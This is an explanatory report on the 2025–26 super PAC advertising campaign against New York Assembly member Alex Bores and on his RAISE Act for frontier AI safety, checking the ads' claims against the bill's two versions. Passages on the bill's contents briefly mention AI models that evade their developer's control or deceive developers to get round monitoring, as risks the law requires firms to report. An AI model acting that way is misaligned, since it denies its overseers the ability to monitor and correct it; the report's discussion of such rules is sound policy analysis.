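# The super PAC advertising campaign against Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act

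## Who was Alex Bores, what was his AI bill, and who paid for the ads against him?

Leading the Future, a political network with money from AI investors and executives, ran an advertising campaign against Alex Bores from November 2025 to June 2026. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for the US House of Representatives in Manhattan. He was a sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The network chose him as its first target of the 2026 elections, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the cost of its campaign at $8 million. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

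### Bores and the race in the 12th district

Bores grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side, studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell, and later earned a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and ads later used that job against him. He then worked at two smaller technology companies, one of which sold software for detecting money laundering. Voters on the Upper East Side elected him to the Assembly in November 2022, and he took his seat the following January.

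In October 2025, Bores entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th congressional district. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner can expect to win the seat. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side and former Nadler aide who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The other candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican best known for attacking Donald Trump.

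### The RAISE Act in two versions

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly in March 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced it in the Senate, where two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, joined as sponsors. The Senate passed it that June. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared its rules to seatbelts and airbags. His office pointed out that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to keep that promise.

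The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a large model's output. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

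Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm", which was death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model had to have either helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with no meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If the harm came through a human wrongdoer's actions, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the wrongdoer's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented the result. The definition would not have covered a chatbot that gave one user bad medical advice.

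Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and let the attorney general see a fuller copy on request. It had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill also barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to act on the bill. New York's governor decides when to request a bill the legislature has passed, and the time limit for acting on it starts only then, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If she had done nothing by the end of the year, the bill would have died. On 19 December 2025 she signed the June text on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it in the new year, an arrangement known in Albany as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the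 replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The name "RAISE Act" therefore refers to two rather different texts, and the sponsors' own publicity did little to distinguish them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), their announcement of the December signing, listed features of the coming replacement, including its maximum fine of $3 million, but did not mention that the text Hochul had just signed allowed fines of up to $30 million. The table compares the June bill with the amending bill, which the New York State Senate published as S. 8828.

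| | Bill that the legislature passed, June 2025 | Amended law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Harm in view | "Critical harm": 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
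| Safety plan | Written protocol, public in redacted form, with a yearly review | Public "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how the company handles catastrophic risk, with a yearly review |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for some events that have hurt nobody yet | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that have already caused death or injury; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
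| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general sues for penalties; a new office in the Department of Financial Services supervises and writes rules |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amended law is stronger in some respects. Its threshold for deaths and injuries is lower, and it adds a third way for a catastrophe to occur, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Frontier developers of any size must publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, although the clause on the attorney general's penalties names only large developers. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also disclose their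 main owners and pay for the new office. That office can issue regulations, a broader power than California gave the agency in charge of its frontier AI law, SB 53.

The losses were larger, though. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes two major ones. The signed law dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models. It also replaced the spending test for deciding which companies the law covers with a revenue test, which can miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues.

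A less visible change concerned early warning. The June bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) whenever the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report of theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, described this as a shift from prevention to documenting disasters after the event. That is nearly right, but developers must still report one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt, which is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

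Hochul's office asked for the rewrite. City & State reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators then bargained back the 72-hour deadline, the requirement for detailed safety plans and the new office. In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained that the June bill would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Bores presented the outcome as a victory, telling City & State that it had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

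Industry had pressed Hochul hard. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" and named Andreessen Horowitz. One industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York during 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Another group, American Innovators, which is close to Andreessen Horowitz, sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. The American Prospect noted that the investor Ron Conway had given to Hochul's campaign while also backing Leading the Future. None of this proves that money changed her mind, and supporters of the bill were raising funds for her too. Bores co-hosted a dinner that October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election, according to a New York Times report cited by San Francisco Public Press.

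### Leading the Future and its donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with a candidate's campaign, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained. Its ads for or against a named candidate count as independent expenditures, which it reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Candidates have to raise money under contribution limits, so a few rich donors to a super PAC can match or outspend a campaign.

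Leading the Future went public in late August 2025, after talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The first backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

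Its backers wanted light regulation, and preferably one set of federal rules. The industry calls AI laws that differ from state to state a "patchwork" and favors preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no such law when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A week earlier, however, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge under that order.

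Leading the Future collects most of the network's money and passes it to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. In the second quarter of 2026 each of them received $10 million, and the parent still had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs policy advocacy campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Think Big paid for the ads against Bores, so the sponsor's name on them did not indicate a link to AI companies or investors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the network's super PACs were hiding some of their spending behind shell companies.

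The network's largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million of the $50.8 million the network raised by the end of 2025, according to FEC filings used in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By August 2026 the two had together given $50 million and the Brockmans $25 million. The network's total is less certain. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported shortly before the primary that it had raised more than $75 million, while the Arizona Capitol Times wrote in August of a $140 million network, a figure that may include pledges.

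Because of Brockman's role, many people described the network as OpenAI's. OpenAI staff dispute that it speaks for the company, which expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. But the two are not fully separate. Lehane advised Brockman on his political giving, which Brockman has described as a service to OpenAI's mission.

Two strategists, Democrat Josh Vlasto and Republican Zac Moffatt, run Leading the Future. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and then worked for New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory.

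Vlasto had also been chief spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane had helped to launch. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the AI donors as drawing on crypto's success in the 2024 elections. Fairshake also worked through one affiliate for each party. It backed friendly candidates and spent heavily against a few unfriendly ones, often on ads that had nothing to do with crypto. In the 2024 primary for a Senate seat in California, it spent about $10 million on ads attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, over campaign donations, and she lost. Whether or not the ads decided that race, other politicians could see that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, wrote that Leading the Future hoped to repeat the crypto industry's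 success in getting a friendlier Congress, and that the Bores race could test whether money would achieve that.

The crypto industry had faced little organised opposition spending, but Leading the Future faced some from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safety rules and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. Super PACs aligned with Public First Action, especially Jobs and Democracy PAC, supported Bores.

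Leading the Future tried to link Bores to people it considered alarmists about AI. "Doomer" is a disparaging word for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and some of its donors and organisations work on catastrophic risk from AI.

### Main events

- **5 March 2025:** Bores introduces the RAISE Act in the Assembly.
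- **12 June 2025:** The State Senate passes the bill; the Assembly also passes it that month.
- **Late August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Gavin Newsom signs California's SB 53.
- **October 2025:** Bores enters the race for Nadler's seat.
- **17 November 2025:** News breaks that Leading the Future has chosen Bores as its first target.
- **Late 2025:** Think Big releases its first ad against him.
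- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act in its June wording, with a deal to amend it.
- **8 January 2026:** Gounardes introduces the amendments in the Senate.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic announces its $20 million for Public First Action.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amendments.
- **May 2026:** The Campaign Legal Center files its complaint with the FEC.
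- **23 June 2026:** Lasher wins the primary and Bores comes second.
- **1 January 2027:** The amended RAISE Act takes effect.

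## What did the campaign say the RAISE Act would do, and was it true?

Leading the Future made most of its case against the RAISE Act in two short texts. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, issued a statement on 17 November 2025, the day they named Bores as a target, and its affiliate Think Big released an ad in December. Both came out before Governor Hochul signed the act, so it is fairest to check them against the bill the legislature had passed in June. But legislators later replaced most of that bill, and one of the network's claims fits the final law better than the June bill.

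### The statement and the ad

Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025). They called the act one of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. They also wrote, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio, that bills like this one would limit economic growth, undermine national security and "leave users exposed to foreign influence and manipulation". They wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework" instead. In the passages that CNBC and TechCrunch published, they did not cite any clause of the bill.

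The ad appeared in the second week of December, while Hochul was negotiating over the bill and six months before the primary. Gold reported in the CNN story *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the super PAC network released it alongside an ad for a Republican candidate in Texas, which did not mention AI directly. The New York ad focused heavily on Bores's wish to regulate AI at the state level. The ad purchase was small compared with what followed. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 to air it, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

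Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a long passage of the ad's script, taken from the Washington Post. The ad said Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI". According to the script, his bill would put state officials in charge of the technology and lead to "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", which would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs" and also "fail to keep people safe". The ad then linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, asked who should be shaping AI safety "for our kids", and called for "one smart national policy". Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) was still quoting the patchwork line the day before the primary.

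The script did not mention that the bill covered only a few very large companies, or that it would have required them to write, publish and follow their own safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also left out biological weapons and mass casualties, which were the bill's actual subject.

It also left out the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This omission is the most interesting because Bores said the bill's opponents had fought that clause fiercely, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025), another CNBC story. He compared the ban to a rule that might have stopped tobacco companies from selling cigarettes they knew to cause cancer. The ban was the bill's most demanding provision and the one most open to serious criticism, but attacking it would have been awkward in front of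 voters already nervous about AI.

### "Albany bureaucrats"

The June bill created no agency. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the state's elected attorney general could sue a company for a fine or a court order. Companies also had to send incident reports and redacted safety plans to the state's homeland security division. No official would have licensed models or approved safety plans in advance, and the bill gave no agency the power to write further rules. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), Bores said companies had to "design your own safety plan and stick to it".

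That summary omits the release ban, which is the starting point for the best argument for the ad's claim. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, objected that legislators had not defined "unreasonable risk" or given any examples or probability threshold, so the meaning of the bill's central term would depend on the attorney general. The complaint about the drafting is correct. Because the attorney general could seek an injunction as well as a fine, a dispute over the term might have delayed the release of a product worth billions. The objection did not come only from opponents of regulation. The commentary quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote on X that some of the key definitions were "overly broad/unclear".

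The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, and judges decide what is reasonable in every negligence case. Reason Foundation also got some of the bill wrong. Its commentary put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people seriously hurt, when the figure was 100, and described annual independent reviews that the legislature had not required. The "Albany bureaucrats" claim is arguable at best for the June bill, which would have given one state official real discretion over one important question, but far less than control over AI.

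The final law includes what the ad described. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), set up an office inside the Department of Financial Services. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. Companies now send their safety reports to this office instead of to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

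The office can make rules, charge large developers for its costs and demand additional reports. No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one. This requirement falls short of a licence, because a company that files and pays does not need approval for the model itself.

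A rewrite in March 2026 made the charge more accurate, although its other changes moved the law towards what industry would accept. The sponsors had bargained for the office, and Senator Gounardes listed it among their gains when he spoke to City & State. When Vlasto repeated in January 2026 that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats", the claim was better supported than when the ad made it. But each company still chooses its own safety methods. A separate bill, S10456 on the New York State Senate's website, would have the office set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. If legislators passed it, the ad's description would be largely accurate.

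### "A chaotic patchwork of state rules"

The patchwork charge makes sense only as a claim about how New York's rules differ from those of other states, since a single state law cannot be a patchwork. In December 2025, the only other state with a law on frontier models was California, with SB 53.

The June bill did differ from SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer list three differences: the release ban, broader incident reporting and higher fines. The two laws also used different tests to decide which companies had to comply. A developer selling in both states would have needed to check each law separately, which is a burden, but "chaotic" seems too strong a description of having two laws.

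But Hochul was already proposing to remove most of the conflict between state laws that Think Big was warning Manhattan voters about. Her proposal to substitute California's wording dates from the second week of December, the same week as the warning, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the version that took shape over the following months copies much of the Californian law directly, including most of its statement of purpose and many of its definitions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. That slightly overstates the similarity, because New York's legislators tightened a few words, but few differences remain.

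| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
| Safety framework | Company explains how it "approaches" the risks | Company describes "in detail" how it "handles" them |
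| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | An incident that has definitely happened | Also a reasonable belief that one has happened |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Oversight | Existing state agencies | New office with power to make rules |

The best case for calling this a patchwork comes from another law firm, Wiley. Its *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the act "another unique state standard" and the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's. Compliance departments do now have two deadlines and two regulators to consider. New York's office could also widen the gap later by issuing its own rules.

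At present, however, the two laws do not impose conflicting requirements. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day limit, and one safety framework written to New York's slightly stricter wording should satisfy both states. The New York office may also let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is created. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark", according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). She had a political interest in describing it that way, but her description is closer to the text of the laws than the ad's is.

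Other states may yet prove the network right about a patchwork of laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that the flood of conflicting frontier AI laws had not arrived, and that bills in Michigan and Utah overlapped with SB 53. A few months later, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which is similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act but adds independent audits, as IAPP reported. Three slightly different state laws would begin to look like a patchwork, though a fairly consistent one.

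Bores agreed in a Tech Brew interview that a patchwork of state rules was a real concern, and said it would not be good to have "50 different rules forever". He told Bellan that he was talking to legislators in other states about standardising their bills, and that American rules should not duplicate the European Union's AI Act. The campaign's "chaotic patchwork" charge was arguable against the June bill, but it is false of the final law.

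### "One smart national policy"

On the need for a federal standard, Bores and the people attacking him claimed to agree. "I strongly agree with that," he said on CNBC in November 2025. They disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. The network wanted them to leave AI to Congress. Bores thought they should act until Congress did, and told Bellan that Congress would be entitled to push the states aside once it had solved the problem. He expected states to try out rules that Washington could later copy, and he told Tech Brew that Congress had passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York had passed 774. (The comparison says something about speed, though nothing about quality.)

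He also said of the network on CNBC, "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever." In February 2026 he called its leaders "clearly liars" and said they talked about a federal standard only to justify overriding the states, according to *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC News story. The network responded that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, Newsday reported in June 2026.

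Some of the record supports Bores. In 2025, companies that wanted light regulation twice failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, including one attempt to suspend them for ten years, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Trump's December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws and threatened some states with a loss of federal funds. The order did ask the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard, but Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the legal authority to override state AI laws.

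Collin McCune, the Andreessen Horowitz executive who had helped to start the network, welcomed Trump's order as "an important first step". But he urged Congress to write a national framework into law, arguing that neither the states nor an order could give companies long-term clarity. This counts against Bores's claim that the network's side didn't want any standard. Bores could fairly have said that its backers were trying to remove state rules before any federal ones existed, and that they were vague about what the federal ones should contain. Moffatt and Vlasto's statement listed goals such as protecting users and creating jobs, but named no duty for developers.

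In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act, which LawAI, a legal think tank, called the best attempt so far at a federal framework. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have required large developers to undergo independent audits. An early version of the RAISE Act had included audits, but Bores removed them because, he told Bellan, industry refused to accept them. On audits, a national policy might have been tougher than the state law the network was fighting.

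The draft did not become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer described three other major proposals in Congress, including one from Trahan herself. Unlike the draft, these would leave stronger state laws in place, and none had passed. A year after the ad, the "one smart national policy" did not exist, so New York would still have had no frontier AI law if it had waited for it.

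### "Crush innovation, cost New York jobs"

Neither the statement nor the quoted part of the ad estimates how many jobs would be lost or explains how the bill would destroy them. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had made a more careful version of the argument months earlier. She told WXXI News (2025) that New York should be encouraging companies to develop AI in the state and that the bill would "push us the other way". Her group preferred a national standard but did not oppose all state regulation. It wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions, instead of one set of duties for the most powerful models.

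The act gives companies little reason to move jobs out of New York, because it applies regardless of where their staff work. Both versions cover any frontier model developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. A developer that moved all its engineers to New Jersey would still have to comply if it offered the model to New Yorkers. A company choosing where to open an office might well still take the law as a sign of what else the state planned to regulate.

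The costs also fall on few companies. A start-up with a small model had no duties under either version, and universities were exempt for academic research. The amended law also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that Hochul has championed. Legislators noted in the amending bill that the major developers had already adopted public safety frameworks voluntarily, so they were already doing much of the work. The release ban was the only part of the June bill that could plausibly have kept a product off the market, and the amended law does not include it.

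Bores replied that rules can help innovation. "The AI that wins is going to be the AI that is trustworthy," he told Bellan. He said he had rejected other bills because of their likely side effects on the industry. His prediction about trust may prove correct, but he had no more evidence for it than his opponents had for theirs.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have measured its effect on jobs during the campaign. California offers better evidence, because its very similar law began to apply in January 2026. A few months later Anthropic, a San Francisco company, announced its Mythos model. LawAI reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks persuaded Trahan to support a federal bill. One model cannot show that the Californian rules did no harm, but it makes it hard to believe that they crushed innovation. New York's act adds some paperwork for a few of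 the richest companies in the industry, and the campaign's claims that it would hurt jobs and crush innovation are unsupported.

### China and national security

People on the network's side of the debate often made the argument about China. Trump had written on social media that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". This would count against the RAISE Act only if the act slowed American developers meaningfully, and the network had no evidence that it would. The network also assumed that Chinese developers would escape the rules.

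On paper, the June bill applied to Chinese companies too, because it covered any company that had spent enough on training and made its model available in New York, wherever it was based. Enforcing a New York fine against a laboratory in Hangzhou would have been difficult. Still, the bill that Moffatt and Vlasto described as a gift to China was tougher on Chinese companies than the law that replaced it, which has a revenue test that may miss some Chinese developers.

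Their claim about security is harder to follow. The bill required developers to protect their models against theft and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", which would cover foreign intelligence services. It also made them report dangerous thefts of model weights. Moffatt and Vlasto could have argued that sending detailed safety plans to state officials would create a new target for spies, since the attorney general could have asked to see almost everything in them, but they did not. Nothing in the bill would have made users more exposed to "foreign influence and manipulation".

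Bores, by contrast, cited China as a reason to regulate AI. Anthropic had just disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model in a large cyberattack. Bores told CNBC that the company had been under no obligation to reveal this, and that the law should require it. His own bill might have done so, because its list of reportable incidents included unauthorised use of a model if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law would probably not require a report of a similar attack unless it caused catastrophic harm. The campaign's claim about China is unsupported, and the text of the June bill contradicts the one about national security.

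### "Fail to keep people safe"

In a single sentence, Think Big accused the bill of being strict enough to crush an industry and too weak to protect anyone, which can both be true of a badly designed law. The second charge is odd in an ad against regulation, but it has more merit than most of the others.

The ad next raised the subject of children, but neither version of the RAISE Act contains anything about them. The act does not deal with chatbots that harm teenagers, and it would cover fraud or deepfakes only as part of a disaster large enough to meet its definitions. Bores acknowledged to Tech Brew that the act was "just handling part" of what needed doing, and said he had other bills on deepfakes and data transparency.

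There are also doubts about how well the act will work on the risks it does cover. Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that neither New York nor California has explained what officials should do with the risk reports they receive. Neither law has a method for analysing serious incidents. Phillips-Robins and Singer also question whether the states have enough expertise to enforce the rules, and think the whole approach could be merely symbolic.

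So the claim is arguable, more so for the final law than for the June bill, which at least banned the most dangerous releases. But the ad's funders wanted New York to leave the matter to Congress, which had no rules of its own, rather than pass a stronger act.

### "Uninformed" and "politically motivated"

Bores answered the "uninformed" charge by telling CNBC that he had a computer science degree, two patents and almost ten years in the industry. He added that if his opponents feared regulation by someone who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". He had spent part of his industry career at a start-up that worked with early transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. In the Tech Brew interview, he said that its products "were not that great" and that the company had gone under.

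Leading the Future's claim that the bill was "uninformed" is false, and how Bores wrote it is better evidence of that than his qualifications. By his account, he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and received their marked-up corrections. He sent a second draft in December and got another round of comments. After publishing the bill in March 2025, he took more corrections and amended it in May and again in June. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies he consulted, according to Bellan. Consultation doesn't guarantee good drafting, and both Clark and Hochul still found parts of the bill too vague.

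The network called the act "politically motivated" but produced no evidence about Bores's motives. Bores wrote his first draft 14 months before he entered the race for Congress, and two Republican senators sponsored the bill. He told The Nation (2026) that he turned to a state law because "nothing was happening at the federal level". Once he was a candidate, he certainly hoped to benefit from the act, and he said openly that AI policy would help him stand out in a crowded field. But most legislators campaign on the laws they have passed, so this is weak evidence of why he wrote it.

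### The switch to "the original RAISE Act"

The network had described the RAISE Act as a threat to the country, but when Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025, she had agreed to a version that closely followed California's SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many people saw this as a concession to the technology industry. They also note that a leaked draft of Trump's executive order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome state law, while the published order did not mention it. To keep attacking the revised act, the network would have had to explain why such rules were dangerous when even the White House no longer singled them out.

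Vlasto instead changed which version of the bill he criticized. In November he and Moffatt had written that "the RAISE Act" was a clear example of patchwork, uninformed and bureaucratic state laws. In February 2026 he sent NBC News a version of the sentence that named "the original RAISE Act as Assemblyman Bores proposed it, which was ultimately rejected" as the example. The rest of the sentence, including its warning about China, was unchanged.

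"Rejected" is misleading. Both houses of the legislature had passed the June bill and Hochul had signed it, according to reports relayed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators were still amending it when Vlasto spoke, and the second chamber passed the amendments on 11 March, according to Wiley. The "rejected" text remained on New York's statute book until Hochul signed the amendments later that month, although it had not taken effect when he spoke.

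Vlasto did have a point about the substance. The amending bill replaced the entire original article, removing both the release ban and the spending test. He would have been right if he had said that Hochul insisted on replacing Bores's bill with a weaker one. Saying so would have been awkward, though, because it meant admitting that the state had already dealt with most of the network's objections. It would also have drawn attention to a flaw in his reused sentence, since a bill that New York had rejected could no longer slow American progress or create an opportunity for China.

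## How did the campaign tie Bores to "doomers", effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried?

Leading the Future offered no evidence in November 2025 for its charge that the RAISE Act was "politically motivated". Over the following months, the network and its affiliate Think Big expanded on the charge by portraying Bores as acting for rich backers with alarming connections. They told reporters that these backers were "doomers" and told voters that the backers were friends of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

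### What reporters heard and what voters saw

In January 2026, Josh Vlasto said in a statement to reporters about a different ad that Bores was pushing his legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", according to City & State. He also spoke to Politico of a "'doomer' ecosystem".

Neither "doomer" nor "effective altruism" appears in the passages that reporters quoted from the December ad and the March mailer. In everything reporters quoted, the network used "doomer" only with the press and mentioned Bankman-Fried only to voters. Some voters may still have seen "doomer" or "effective altruism", because Think Big sent out far more material than the press described. In The New York Editorial Board's interview *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), the journalist Nicole Gelinas told Bores that she got several text messages about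 him every day and a hostile flyer most days.

| Date | Form | Audience | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Statement by Moffatt and Vlasto | Reporters | "ideological and politically motivated legislation" |
| December 2025 | Ad | Voters | "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" |
| January 2026 | Statement by Vlasto | Reporters | "ideologically motivated doomer supporters" |
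| March 2026 | Mailer | Voters | "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress" |

The term "doomer" was already popular among opponents of AI regulation. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. This was in November 2025, shortly before the network named Bores as its target.

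"Doomer" would have been a poor choice for a mass audience. Unlike Bankman-Fried's name, the word would have needed explaining to many Manhattan voters, and some of them might then have sided with the doomers. In a Pew survey that June, more than half of Americans said AI posed a high risk to society, according to the Washington Post passage on Slashdot.

The two messages also conflicted. Calling a politician a doomer implies that he is too frightened of AI. Yet Think Big told voters that Bores's bill would fail to keep people safe, and ended its ad with a call for national standards for "safe AI". A viewer who believed the ad might have wanted stricter rules than those in Bores's bill.

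Vlasto's stated aim was to make Bores look like an outlier. That description is hard to defend for his bill, whose sponsors included two Republican senators and his main rival, Micah Lasher, but it fits his priorities better. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, argued in a fundraising appeal, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), that Bores might become the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority. Neyman meant this as praise.

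### The second half of the December ad

After attacking the bill, Think Big said in its ad that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". The ad showed an orange prison-style jumpsuit and a newspaper story about a fundraiser for Governor Hochul. Think Big then asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

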